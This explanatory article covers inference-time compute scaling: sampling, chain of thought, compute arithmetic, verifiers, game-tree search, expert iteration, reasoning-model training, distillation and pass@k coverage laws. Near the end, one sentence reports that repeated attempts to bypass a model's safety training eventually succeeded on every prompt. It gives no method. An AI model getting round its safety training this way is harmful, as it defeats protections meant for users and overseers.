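# Scaling inference-time compute: sampling, search and extended reasoning in AI models

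## What does it mean to spend more compute on an answer?

Inference-time scaling means giving a trained AI model more computation, or "compute", while it works on a problem, in the hope of a better answer. The model may use the extra compute to reason at greater length, make many separate attempts, or search through partial solutions. A developer pays for training compute once, to produce the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input, while whoever runs the model pays for inference compute with every question.

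Until about 2024, developers tried to improve models mostly by using more compute to train them. OpenAI drew attention to another approach, using more compute to answer questions, when it introduced its o1 model in September 2024. It published two charts of o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition, one showing accuracy rising with training compute and the other showing it rising with the compute used to answer.

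### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines this loop as running until the software draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

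Why draw at random, when the software could simply take the likeliest token each time? According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), text that a model produces that way tends to be dull and repetitive. Most systems instead use a setting called temperature, written T, which controls how adventurous the draw is. If zᵢ is the score of token i, then

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

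Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 changes them to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and raising it to 2 gives about 47, 33 and 19.

Small chances of a detour add up over a long answer. If the likeliest token had a 99 per cent chance at every one of 1,000 steps, a sampled answer would follow the likeliest path all the way only about once in 23,000 tries. And since every later token depends on the ones before it, an early detour can lead to a different method and a different result. That is why the same model, given the same question twice, can be right once and wrong once. (It can also reach the same result in two different wordings.)

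A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Given 47 × 86, a model might output 4,042 immediately, or it might first write that 47 × 80 is 3,760, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that these sum to 4,042. The model makes one pass through the network for each token, and each pass uses the same number of layers whether the next token is a comma or the solution. A model that has to answer immediately must therefore find the result within a pass or two. Writing out steps helps because it gives the model more passes, with the earlier partial results as input. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to experiments from 2022 and 2023, in which written steps raised scores on arithmetic, symbolic and commonsense problems. Those experiments relied on the wording of the prompt to get the model to write steps. Developers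 have since built reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to write long and useful chains of thought.

### What training and answering cost

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For a model with N parameters, two approximations cover most purposes:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × number of training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N × number of tokens processed

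How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives both numbers. Running the model on a token uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which gives the 2. Training needs the same forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. The backward pass calculates one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the values flowing between layers. Each set takes as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4, for a total of 6.

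Chinchilla is a convenient example. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained this 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their theory of how to divide a training budget between model size and data.

| Work done with a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One generated token | 1 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
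| One answer of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 answers of 10,000 tokens each | 1 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

A hundred long attempts at one question take a thousand times as much compute as one short answer, but still only about a four-millionth of the compute used in training. If many people use the model, though, inference can overtake training. Training on a token takes three times as much compute as processing one at inference, so this happens when the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, here 4.2 trillion. That is 4.2 billion short answers, or 4.2 million questions with a hundred long attempts each. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, note that demand for a popular model can exceed billions of tokens a day. At ten billion a day, this model would get there in about fourteen months.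 Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* likewise finds that inference over a model's lifetime often takes far more compute than its training.

The formulas are approximate. The token count for inference includes what the model reads as well as what it writes, so a 1,000-token answer about a 9,000-token document takes ten times the compute the table shows. The formulas also leave out a part of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to all the earlier ones, that grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model gives the size of this part, relative to everything else, as the length of the text divided by eight times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network). At a width of 8,000, which is typical of a large model, the omitted part is at most 16 per cent of the rest for a 10,000-token text and equals the rest at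 about 64,000 tokens.

Chinchilla is also a dense model, which means it uses every parameter to process every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. For these models, N should count only the parameters that each token uses.

The training figure is from 2022. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size, on 15 trillion tokens, which by the same formula takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating a token still takes the same amount of compute, since the model is no larger.

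### Three ways to spend more

Hariri and colleagues picture everything a model could write in response to a question as a tree. The question is the root, each possible next token starts a branch, and each finished answer is a leaf. With the weights fixed, extra compute can extend one path, generate many finished answers, or explore partial paths and drop the poor ones.

Take a puzzle: make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once with ordinary arithmetic. (One solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4.)

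Sequential scaling uses the compute budget on a single, longer line of reasoning. The model might try 4 × 7 = 28, find that the two eights cannot make the 4 it needs to subtract, then start again from 8 ÷ 8. A controlling program can lengthen the attempt by blocking the end token or by adding text that prompts the model to continue. Sequential scaling is simple to run, but if its one line of reasoning starts from a misreading of the problem, the model has to detect and correct the mistake itself.

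Parallel scaling runs many independent attempts at a problem. Some may begin with 4 × 7 and others with 8 ÷ 8, and one success among a hundred may be enough. Coverage, or pass@k, measures the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that drawing more samples gains nothing if every sample makes the same mistake. The system also has to pick one answer, and it can pick a wrong one even when the correct one is among the samples.

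Tree search evaluates partial solutions before they are finished. A program might ask the model for several first steps, score the resulting partial solutions, and continue only from the best. Suppose one branch computes 8 ÷ 4 = 2 and 8 − 7 = 1. The remaining 2 and 1 can make at most 3, which is too small for the target, so the program can safely drop that branch. Few real problems allow such a decisive test, so the score is usually an estimate. If the program drops every partial solution that leads to a correct answer, it cannot recover one by using more compute later.

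The same number of tokens can therefore be used in quite different ways. In the example, generating a million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations whether they form one chain of thought or a hundred shorter ones, though attention adds more operations for the single chain. The hundred chains can run in parallel on separate hardware, while the single chain has to be generated one token after another. For this reason, Hariri and colleagues argue that a benchmark score means little without the procedure that produced it, and a "budget" alone doesn't specify that procedure. Many systems also combine approaches, for instance by searching over partial solutions and then voting among the finished ones.

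Compute can also be used to adapt the model to the task at hand by changing its weights or its hidden states (the numbers it holds internally while processing text). *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this separately from extra computation with a fixed model.

### Verifiers

A verifier is any program or model that judges whether an answer, or a step towards it, is right. The verifier for the number puzzle is a few lines of code that check the arithmetic and confirm that each number appears once. Tasks like this suit extra compute well because they are hard to solve but easy to check, so a verifier can pick a correct answer out of many unreliable attempts. Zhao expects inference compute to scale best on them. Computer programs that come with tests are another example, but essays and personal advice have no such check.

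A system answering a new question has no answer key, so its verifier has to work without one. Even a program that checks answers may miss errors. Suppose a model solves a coding problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the available tests wrongly accept 1 per cent of faulty programs. Then about ten faulty programs pass for every correct one. Drawing ten times as many samples produces more of both but does not change the ratio, so beyond some point it is better to spend money on stricter tests than on more samples.

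When no program can check an answer, developers use a learned verifier, which may be a model trained to score answers or a general language model instructed to act as a judge. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, which makes it useful for tree search. All of these verifiers only estimate correctness, and they have systematic faults. Hariri and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges favour longer answers and that the order in which answers appear affects the verdict. Picking the top-scoring answer from a large pool makes such faults worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the verifier overrates.

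### Reading a chart with a logarithmic compute axis

Most results on inference compute appear on charts where the score runs up the side on an ordinary scale and compute runs along the bottom on a logarithmic one. Each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor, often ten. A straight line on such a chart means

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same b points.

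Say a model scores 20 per cent when it spends 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations on each question, and gains 15 points with each tenfold increase. It reaches 35 per cent at 1.4 × 10¹⁵, 50 per cent at 1.4 × 10¹⁶ and 65 per cent at 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The last 15 points take a hundred times as much additional compute as the first 15, but the scores form a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares this kind of chart with the familiar chart of Moore's law, which has its logarithmic scale on the vertical axis. A straight line on the Moore's law chart understates exponential progress, whereas one on the inference chart makes progress look better than it is, because compute has to grow exponentially for the score to keep rising at a constant rate.

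Such a line cannot continue forever, because scores stop at 100 per cent. Over a wide enough range of compute it becomes an S-curve, flat at the bottom and near the top. Ord observed that plain repeated sampling, the crudest method, also gives a nearly straight line between about 20 and 80 per cent. A straight line is therefore not evidence that a model uses its extra compute well. OpenAI's chart for o1 could not show whether o1 does, because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis.

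Comparing whole curves is more informative. A curve that moves to the left reaches the same scores with a constant factor less compute, which is useful but modest when the compute needed grows exponentially. Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher ceiling more substantial progress. He gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, a technique that lets game-playing programs skip moves that cannot affect the result. This halves the exponent in the compute needed to look ahead and so doubles the slope.

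The curves also need to cover some of the same compute levels for the models to be compared. When OpenAI presented o3, a chart showed it scoring far above o1 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, a benchmark OpenAI had tuned o3 for. But the lower-compute version of o3 used more than ten times as much compute as the lowest-compute o1, and the higher-compute version used more than a thousand times as much. The chart did not show both models at any one level of compute, so readers could not tell how much of the gap came from a better model and how much from more compute.

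## How did search in game programs lead to reasoning models?

Game programs used extra compute to make better decisions long before language models existed. A chess program with more time or a faster machine can look further ahead, and a rating scale measures how much that helps. Researchers later found that a neural network could learn from the results of its own search. They now train reasoning models with a simplified version of this method that leaves out the search tree.

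### Search depth in chess

A classical chess program examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on to a chosen depth. It scores the positions at that depth with a formula, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Chess programmers call one player's turn a ply.

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs co-built Belle, a chess machine that searched eight plies deep when it won its first computer championship in 1978. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*, it was also the first computer to earn that title. Thompson tested the value of depth by making Belle play against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that the extra ply gained an average of 246 Elo points at depths of 3 to 8, and 217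 in a second experiment at depths of 4 to 9. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means an expected score of about 75 per cent. If each ply multiplies the number of positions by about 5.5, these gains come to roughly 90 to 100 points per doubling of compute, so rating again rises roughly in a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

Thompson played only 20 games per pairing, though. By Heinz's formula, a score of 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true expected score between 56 and 94 per cent, or a lead of about 40 to 480 Elo points. Heinz therefore repeated the test with a commercial program, Fritz 6, and at least 1,050 games per pairing. Searching 7 plies instead of 6 added 169 points, but searching 12 instead of 11 added only 84. As depth increased, the deeper searcher won fewer games and drew more, while losing about as often. Heinz tested only one program, and part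 of the decline may come from the Elo scale itself, since frequent draws compress rating differences.

IBM's Deep Blue was the high point of this approach. It examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. People had written its chess knowledge by hand, so it could play nothing else. It also did not learn from its searches, so evaluating billions of positions made it no better at judging the next one.

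### Monte Carlo tree search

Go has up to 362 possible moves in a position, and nobody had written a good formula for scoring its positions. Go programmers therefore turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which examines promising lines far more often than poor ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi, use a neural network to guide the search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and a value from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

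The program builds its tree through many simulations, each with four steps:

1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program follows the branch with the highest value of Q + U (defined below) until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
2. Expand. It adds this position to the tree, with a branch for every legal move, and stores the network's probability P on each branch.
3. Evaluate. It takes the network's value for the new position. Earlier Go programs played a fast game to the end instead and recorded who won.
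4. Back up. It returns along the path, adds one to the visit count N of each branch, and updates Q, the average of all the values found beneath that branch. The value changes sign at every turn, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the second part of the selection rule, which AlphaZero shares, as

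U(a) = c × P(a) × √(total visits to the position) ÷ (1 + N(a)),

where a is a move and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A move that the network likes but the search has hardly tried gets a large U, which shrinks as visits build up, so in the long run Q decides.

Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is 1. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 70 visits and an average value of 0.50. Its U is 0.6 × 10 ÷ 71, or about 0.08, for a total of 0.58. Move B has a probability of 0.3, 25 visits and an average value of 0.55. Its U is about 0.12, for a total of 0.67. The next simulation tries B, although the network initially gave A twice the probability. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

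Averaging also protects the search from the network's mistakes. A classical program passes the best score back up the tree, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, suggest that averaging over many positions lets such errors cancel. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, and won 28 of their 100 games without a loss. It also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time. (The position counts do not compare compute, because evaluating a position with a large network takes far more work than applying a formula.)

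### What search added in Go and poker

AlphaGo Zero shows unusually clearly how much search helped, because its developers rated the same network with and without it. With five seconds of search per move, the program reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, when it played the move the network considered most probable, it reached 3,055. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. The network's rating was still close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors.

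Poker needed a different kind of search, because players cannot see each other's cards. The best way to play a hand depends on what the opponent believes about all the hands the player might hold, so a program cannot analyse the current situation in isolation. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which in 2017 beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. Their paper *Libratus* (2017) describes a strategy called a blueprint, computed in advance for a simplified version of the whole game. During play, a second component works out a more detailed strategy for the current situation and ensures that it fits the blueprint. A third improves the blueprint in response to how opponents play.

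Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Facebook AI estimates that it would have won about five dollars a hand if each chip were worth a dollar, and attributes the result partly to a new search algorithm that runs during play. Training Pluribus cost less than 150 dollars of computing, and it played on 28 processor cores.

In a talk at the TED AI conference in October 2024, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This is one researcher's figure for one game, and the ratio may differ elsewhere. Brown was already applying the lesson to language models in early 2023. In an interview with Imbue (2023), he observed that researchers were scaling up training while "the inference cost is still fixed". He joined OpenAI that year and worked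 on o1.

### Expert iteration

Search improves a program's move, but without further training the program has to repeat the work every time. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber proposed a way to keep the benefit in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which they tested on the board game Hex. They called the slow search the expert and the fast network the apprentice. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), another essay by Ord, notes that DeepMind and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached the same idea independently. The algorithm, called expert iteration, runs as follows in its AlphaZero form:

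1. Begin with a network whose weights are random.
2. Make the program play against itself, with a search guided by the network before every move. For each position, record π, the share of visits that each move received.
3. At the end of the game, record the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 for the player to move.
4. Adjust the network so that its move probabilities p come closer to π and its value v comes closer to z.
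5. Return to step 2 with the improved network.

Step 4 minimises the loss (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better training targets.

Without some randomness, the search may only confirm the network's existing move choices. AlphaGo Zero therefore replaced a quarter of the move probability at the root of each search with random noise, so that the search would sometimes explore moves the network had rated as unlikely.

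AlphaGo Zero started from random play and, after 36 hours of training, overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Its developers also trained a network with the same architecture on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately, at 54 per cent against 49, but imitating people limited how well it could play, and the self-taught network surpassed it within a day of training.

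Most of the compute in this kind of training goes to inference. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 of its first-generation AI chips to generate games and only 64 second-generation chips to train the networks on them.

### Language models that learn from their own answers

Expert iteration relies on exact rules, which let a program explore any line of play and tell who has won. Mathematics problems with known answers offer part of this, since a program can check the final result even when it cannot judge the reasoning. Eric Zelikman and colleagues used this kind of check in STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022). They had a model write out its reasoning for many questions, then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the attempts that reached the right answer. When the model failed, they gave it the correct answer and prompted it for reasoning that would lead there. They then repeated the cycle.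 On a test of commonsense questions, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5 per cent, about the same as a model 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly.

ReST-EM, which Avi Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), drops the hints and samples many more solutions, 32 for each mathematics problem. If p(y) is the probability that the model writes solution y, then keeping only correct solutions gives

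q(y) = p(y) ÷ (probability that the model answers correctly) for correct y, and 0 for the rest.

Fine-tuning moves the model towards q. The model learned more from its own filtered solutions than from solutions written by people. Repeating the cycle kept improving results in mathematics, but a second round made them worse in programming.

In both methods, sampling and checking replace tree search as the expert, and fine-tuning trains the apprentice to imitate the results. But AlphaZero can search any position during a match because the rules are always available, while STaR's filter needs an answer key, so it can't be used on a new question. A correct final answer can also hide faulty reasoning, which the model then learns. The model also learns nothing from problems it never solves. If it succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, 32 samples have about an 81 per cent chance of including a correct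 one, but at 0.1 per cent the chance is only 3 per cent.

### How OpenAI and DeepSeek trained reasoning models

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it said that it had trained the model by large-scale reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the algorithm or the training data. On that year's AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74 per cent with one attempt per problem, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12 per cent.

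The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of its R1 model in January 2025. It first trained a version called R1-Zero from a base model, using questions whose answers a program could check. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer earns a reward r for being correct, plus a small one for following the required format. Training then weights each answer by

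(r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group,

raising the probability of answers with a positive weight and lowering that of the others. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. STaR throws wrong answers away, whereas this method learns from them too.

DeepSeek did not reward individual steps or show R1-Zero examples of good reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's answers became longer, and it began to go back and check its work. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, DeepSeek trained the final R1 in more stages. It started with a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model wrote new solutions, and DeepSeek fine-tuned on the ones that passed a filter, much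 as STaR had done at a far smaller scale, before a last round of reinforcement learning.

R1 uses no explicit tree search. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search and reported that it did not scale, because text branches in far more ways than a chess game and the company could not train a reliable model to score unfinished reasoning. R1 may try an approach, drop it and start another, but it does so within one continuous text. The tokens it generates determine when it backtracks or stops, and no separate program counts visits or averages values. AlphaZero's network learns to copy the stronger play that search produces, whereas R1-Zero's training adjusts the model directly based on reward.

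Forethought describes a full version of expert iteration for language models, in which a model reasons at length, a new model learns to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning, and the cycle repeats with the new model. Ord thinks this might work but could also stall early or need a larger model each round. Forecasts depend a good deal on whether AI companies can run such a loop.

### Moving long reasoning into smaller models and shorter answers

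Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 samples collected with R1. The table gives the scores DeepSeek reported, in per cent, for four of them, all built on Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. LiveCodeBench tests programming.

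| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scores 7 to 9 points below the teacher on each test, and the smallest student loses most of the teacher's ability. Copying the teacher was still a much better way to train a small model than reinforcement learning from scratch. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained directly with the R1-Zero method scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the student of the same size.

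The larger students save less compute than their size suggests. R1 has 671 billion parameters, but as a mixture of experts it uses only about 37 billion for each token. The 32-billion-parameter student needs much less memory, but it does nearly as much arithmetic per token and still writes a long chain of thought. Niu and colleagues distinguish such offline training from improvement during use, because it helps only once the new weights are in use.

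In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Dacheng Li, Shiyi Cao and colleagues tested what a student model learns from long solutions. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 of them and raised its AIME score by 40 points, to 56.7 per cent. Training on solutions with wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, but shuffling or deleting the steps lowered it much more. So the student seems to learn mainly how a long solution is organised, and it still has to rely on knowledge it already had.

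Long reasoning can't always be distilled into short answers. After 40 days of training to imitate its own search, AlphaGo Zero's network was still more than 2,000 Elo points weaker when it played without search. Ping Yu and colleagues found a similar limit in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). They trained a model to skip the intermediate text on several tasks, such as judging the quality of answers, but could not do so on mathematics word problems that needed a chain of thought.

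Shortening the chain of thought has worked better than removing it. In *TokenSkip* (2025), Heming Xia and colleagues deleted the less important tokens from a model's own solutions and fine-tuned the model on what remained. On grade-school mathematics problems, the average chain of a 14-billion-parameter model shrank from 313 tokens to 181, while its accuracy fell by less than 0.4 per cent. These problems are easy and have short solutions, so a model might not be able to cut the same share from the thousands of tokens it may need for a competition problem.

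## How often is at least one of many sampled answers right?

The simplest way to spend more compute on a question is to ask it again. If every attempt has the same probability p of being correct, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 300. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has a 1 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

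On a benchmark of M problems, coverage is the average of this quantity over the problems:

coverage = (1/M) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

Putting a model's average accuracy into the first formula overestimates coverage, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its average accuracy is 50 per cent, so the formula gives 99.9 per cent coverage after ten attempts, but the true figure stays at 50 per cent however many samples the model produces.

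### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage grows with the number of attempts. (This is Bradley Brown, not the Noam Brown who built the poker programs.) The five problem sets were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs that a program can check (MiniF2F-MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and real software issues from GitHub (SWE-bench Lite). For the first four, they sampled 10,000 answers per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models, and they also tried smaller models on MATH and CodeContests. For SWE-bench Lite, they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and sampled only 250 attempts per issue, because each attempt is a session of reading and editing code.

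| Task and model | Coverage with few attempts | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% (1 attempt) | 56% (250) |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) |
| MATH, Pythia 160M | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| CodeContests, Gemma 2B | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43 per cent of issues. Sampling a cheap model several times could also cost less than sampling an expensive one once. Five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of the issues for 10.80 dollars in total, while one attempt per issue by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for 51 dollars. With equal compute, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model was almost always ahead on CodeContests.

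A model with 10,000 tries may also guess a correct number without solving the problem. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers from the smaller Llama and judged over 90 per cent of it valid. They did not do this for Pythia 160M, a tiny model by current standards. Some of its 57 per cent on MATH may well be luck, since many of the answers are small whole numbers. The software results had a different weakness, because 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. Removing those issues made little difference to the findings.

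For most tasks and models, Brown and colleagues could describe coverage c with an exponentiated power law,

c ≈ exp(a × kᵇ),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. With a = −2 and b = −0.3, for example, coverage is 14 per cent after one attempt, 37 after 10, 61 after 100, 78 after 1,000 and 88 after 10,000. The first two tenfold increases in attempts add 23 or 24 points each, which gives the nearly straight stretch that Ord described on charts with a logarithmic compute axis. Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways, so a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of the stronger one's samples to reach the same coverage.

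The 8-billion-parameter Llama's curve on MiniF2F-MATH clearly departed from the formula. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, so they had no curve to fit.

### Why the average follows a power law

The formula's good fits are surprising because, when coverage is close to 1, it predicts that the share of unsolved problems falls as a power of k. The chance that all k samples fail on any one problem is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 128 MATH problems with the Pythia models. The failure rate on each problem did fall exponentially, but the average over the same problems followed a power law.

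The explanation is that problems vary widely in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, and any further rise in the average depends on problems where p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is near zero. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the number of problems falls gradually as p approaches zero, some always remain that need ten or a hundred times more attempts.

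Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose that for small p the density of problems with success rate p is about C × pᵇ⁻¹, where b is now a positive number. For small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ, so at large k

average failure ≈ ∫ C × pᵇ⁻¹ × e⁻ᵏᵖ dp = C × Γ(b) × k⁻ᵇ,

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. They also proved the converse under mild conditions: if average failure falls as k⁻ᵇ, the density near zero must have this form.

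The distribution called Beta(½, ½) makes a good example. It is U-shaped, with many very easy problems, many very hard ones and an average p of 0.5. The average failure rate after k attempts is

½ × ¾ × ⅚ × … × (2k − 1)/(2k).

The table compares it with a benchmark on which every problem has p = 0.5.

| Attempts | Unsolved, Beta(½, ½) | Unsolved, all p = 0.5 | Chance that the next attempt solves a still-unsolved Beta problem |
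|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.001 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.056 | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.5% |

Both benchmarks give the same score on a single attempt. Their scores diverge with more attempts because the chance that the next attempt succeeds keeps falling (last column), since each failure is evidence that the problem is one of the hard ones.

Here the exponent b is ½, so halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the general factor as 2^(1/b), which is about ten when b is 0.3. The paper also allows for problems that a model cannot solve, where p is exactly zero and extra samples don't help.

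Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons benchmarks have this kind of spread. Benchmark writers may deliberately mix difficulties, and researchers may be more likely to pursue and publish neat patterns. The power law does not hold when the hard tail is missing. In data on repeated attempts to bypass models' safety training, attempts against one model eventually succeeded on every prompt, and their average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The exponent is therefore specific to a model and a set of problems, and there is no good reason to apply it to another set.

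### Forecasting coverage from a few samples

Measuring pass@10,000 directly takes at least 10,000 samples per problem. The standard estimator of pass@k works only when k is no larger than the number of samples drawn. If 2 of 100 samples are correct, it estimates pass@10 as the share of all possible groups of ten from those 100 that contain at least one correct answer, about 19 per cent. It cannot estimate pass@1,000 from those 100 samples.

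Researchers usually estimated coverage for larger numbers of samples (k) by plotting the measured part of the curve on logarithmic axes and extending a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this goes wrong. All the points on the curve come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also set in only at values of k beyond the data. Some of the extended lines predicted coverage above 100 per cent.

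Their alternative is to estimate the spread of difficulty first. They assume that success rates follow a Beta distribution, choose the one that makes the observed successes and failures most likely, and use it to calculate coverage at any k. They also distribute samples unevenly. Whether a problem has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75 hardly matters at k = 1,000, so each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. They tested the method on existing datasets with 10,000 recorded attempts for each of 100 to 200 problems. Using 10,000 samples in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem, it predicted coverage up to k = 1,000 better than the straight line did. It was also more accurate than an earlier distribution-fitting method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which consistently underestimated coverage at large k.

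All such forecasts are unreliable when p is tiny. If a model solves one problem once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 100,000, a test of 100 samples on each will most likely find no correct answer to either. The chance of finding none is 90 per cent for the easier problem and 99.9 per cent for the harder. Yet with 10,000 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the easier problem and has less than a 10 per cent chance of solving the harder one. The forecast therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution where there is least data. A Beta distribution also gives no weight to p = 0, so it predicts that coverage will approach 100 per cent even on a benchmark with problems the model can never solve. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the true distribution may not be a Beta, and they could not measure success rates below one in 10,000. Their method also assumes that attempts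 are independent, which excludes systems that learn from their earlier failures.

### Do reasoning models still gain from more samples?

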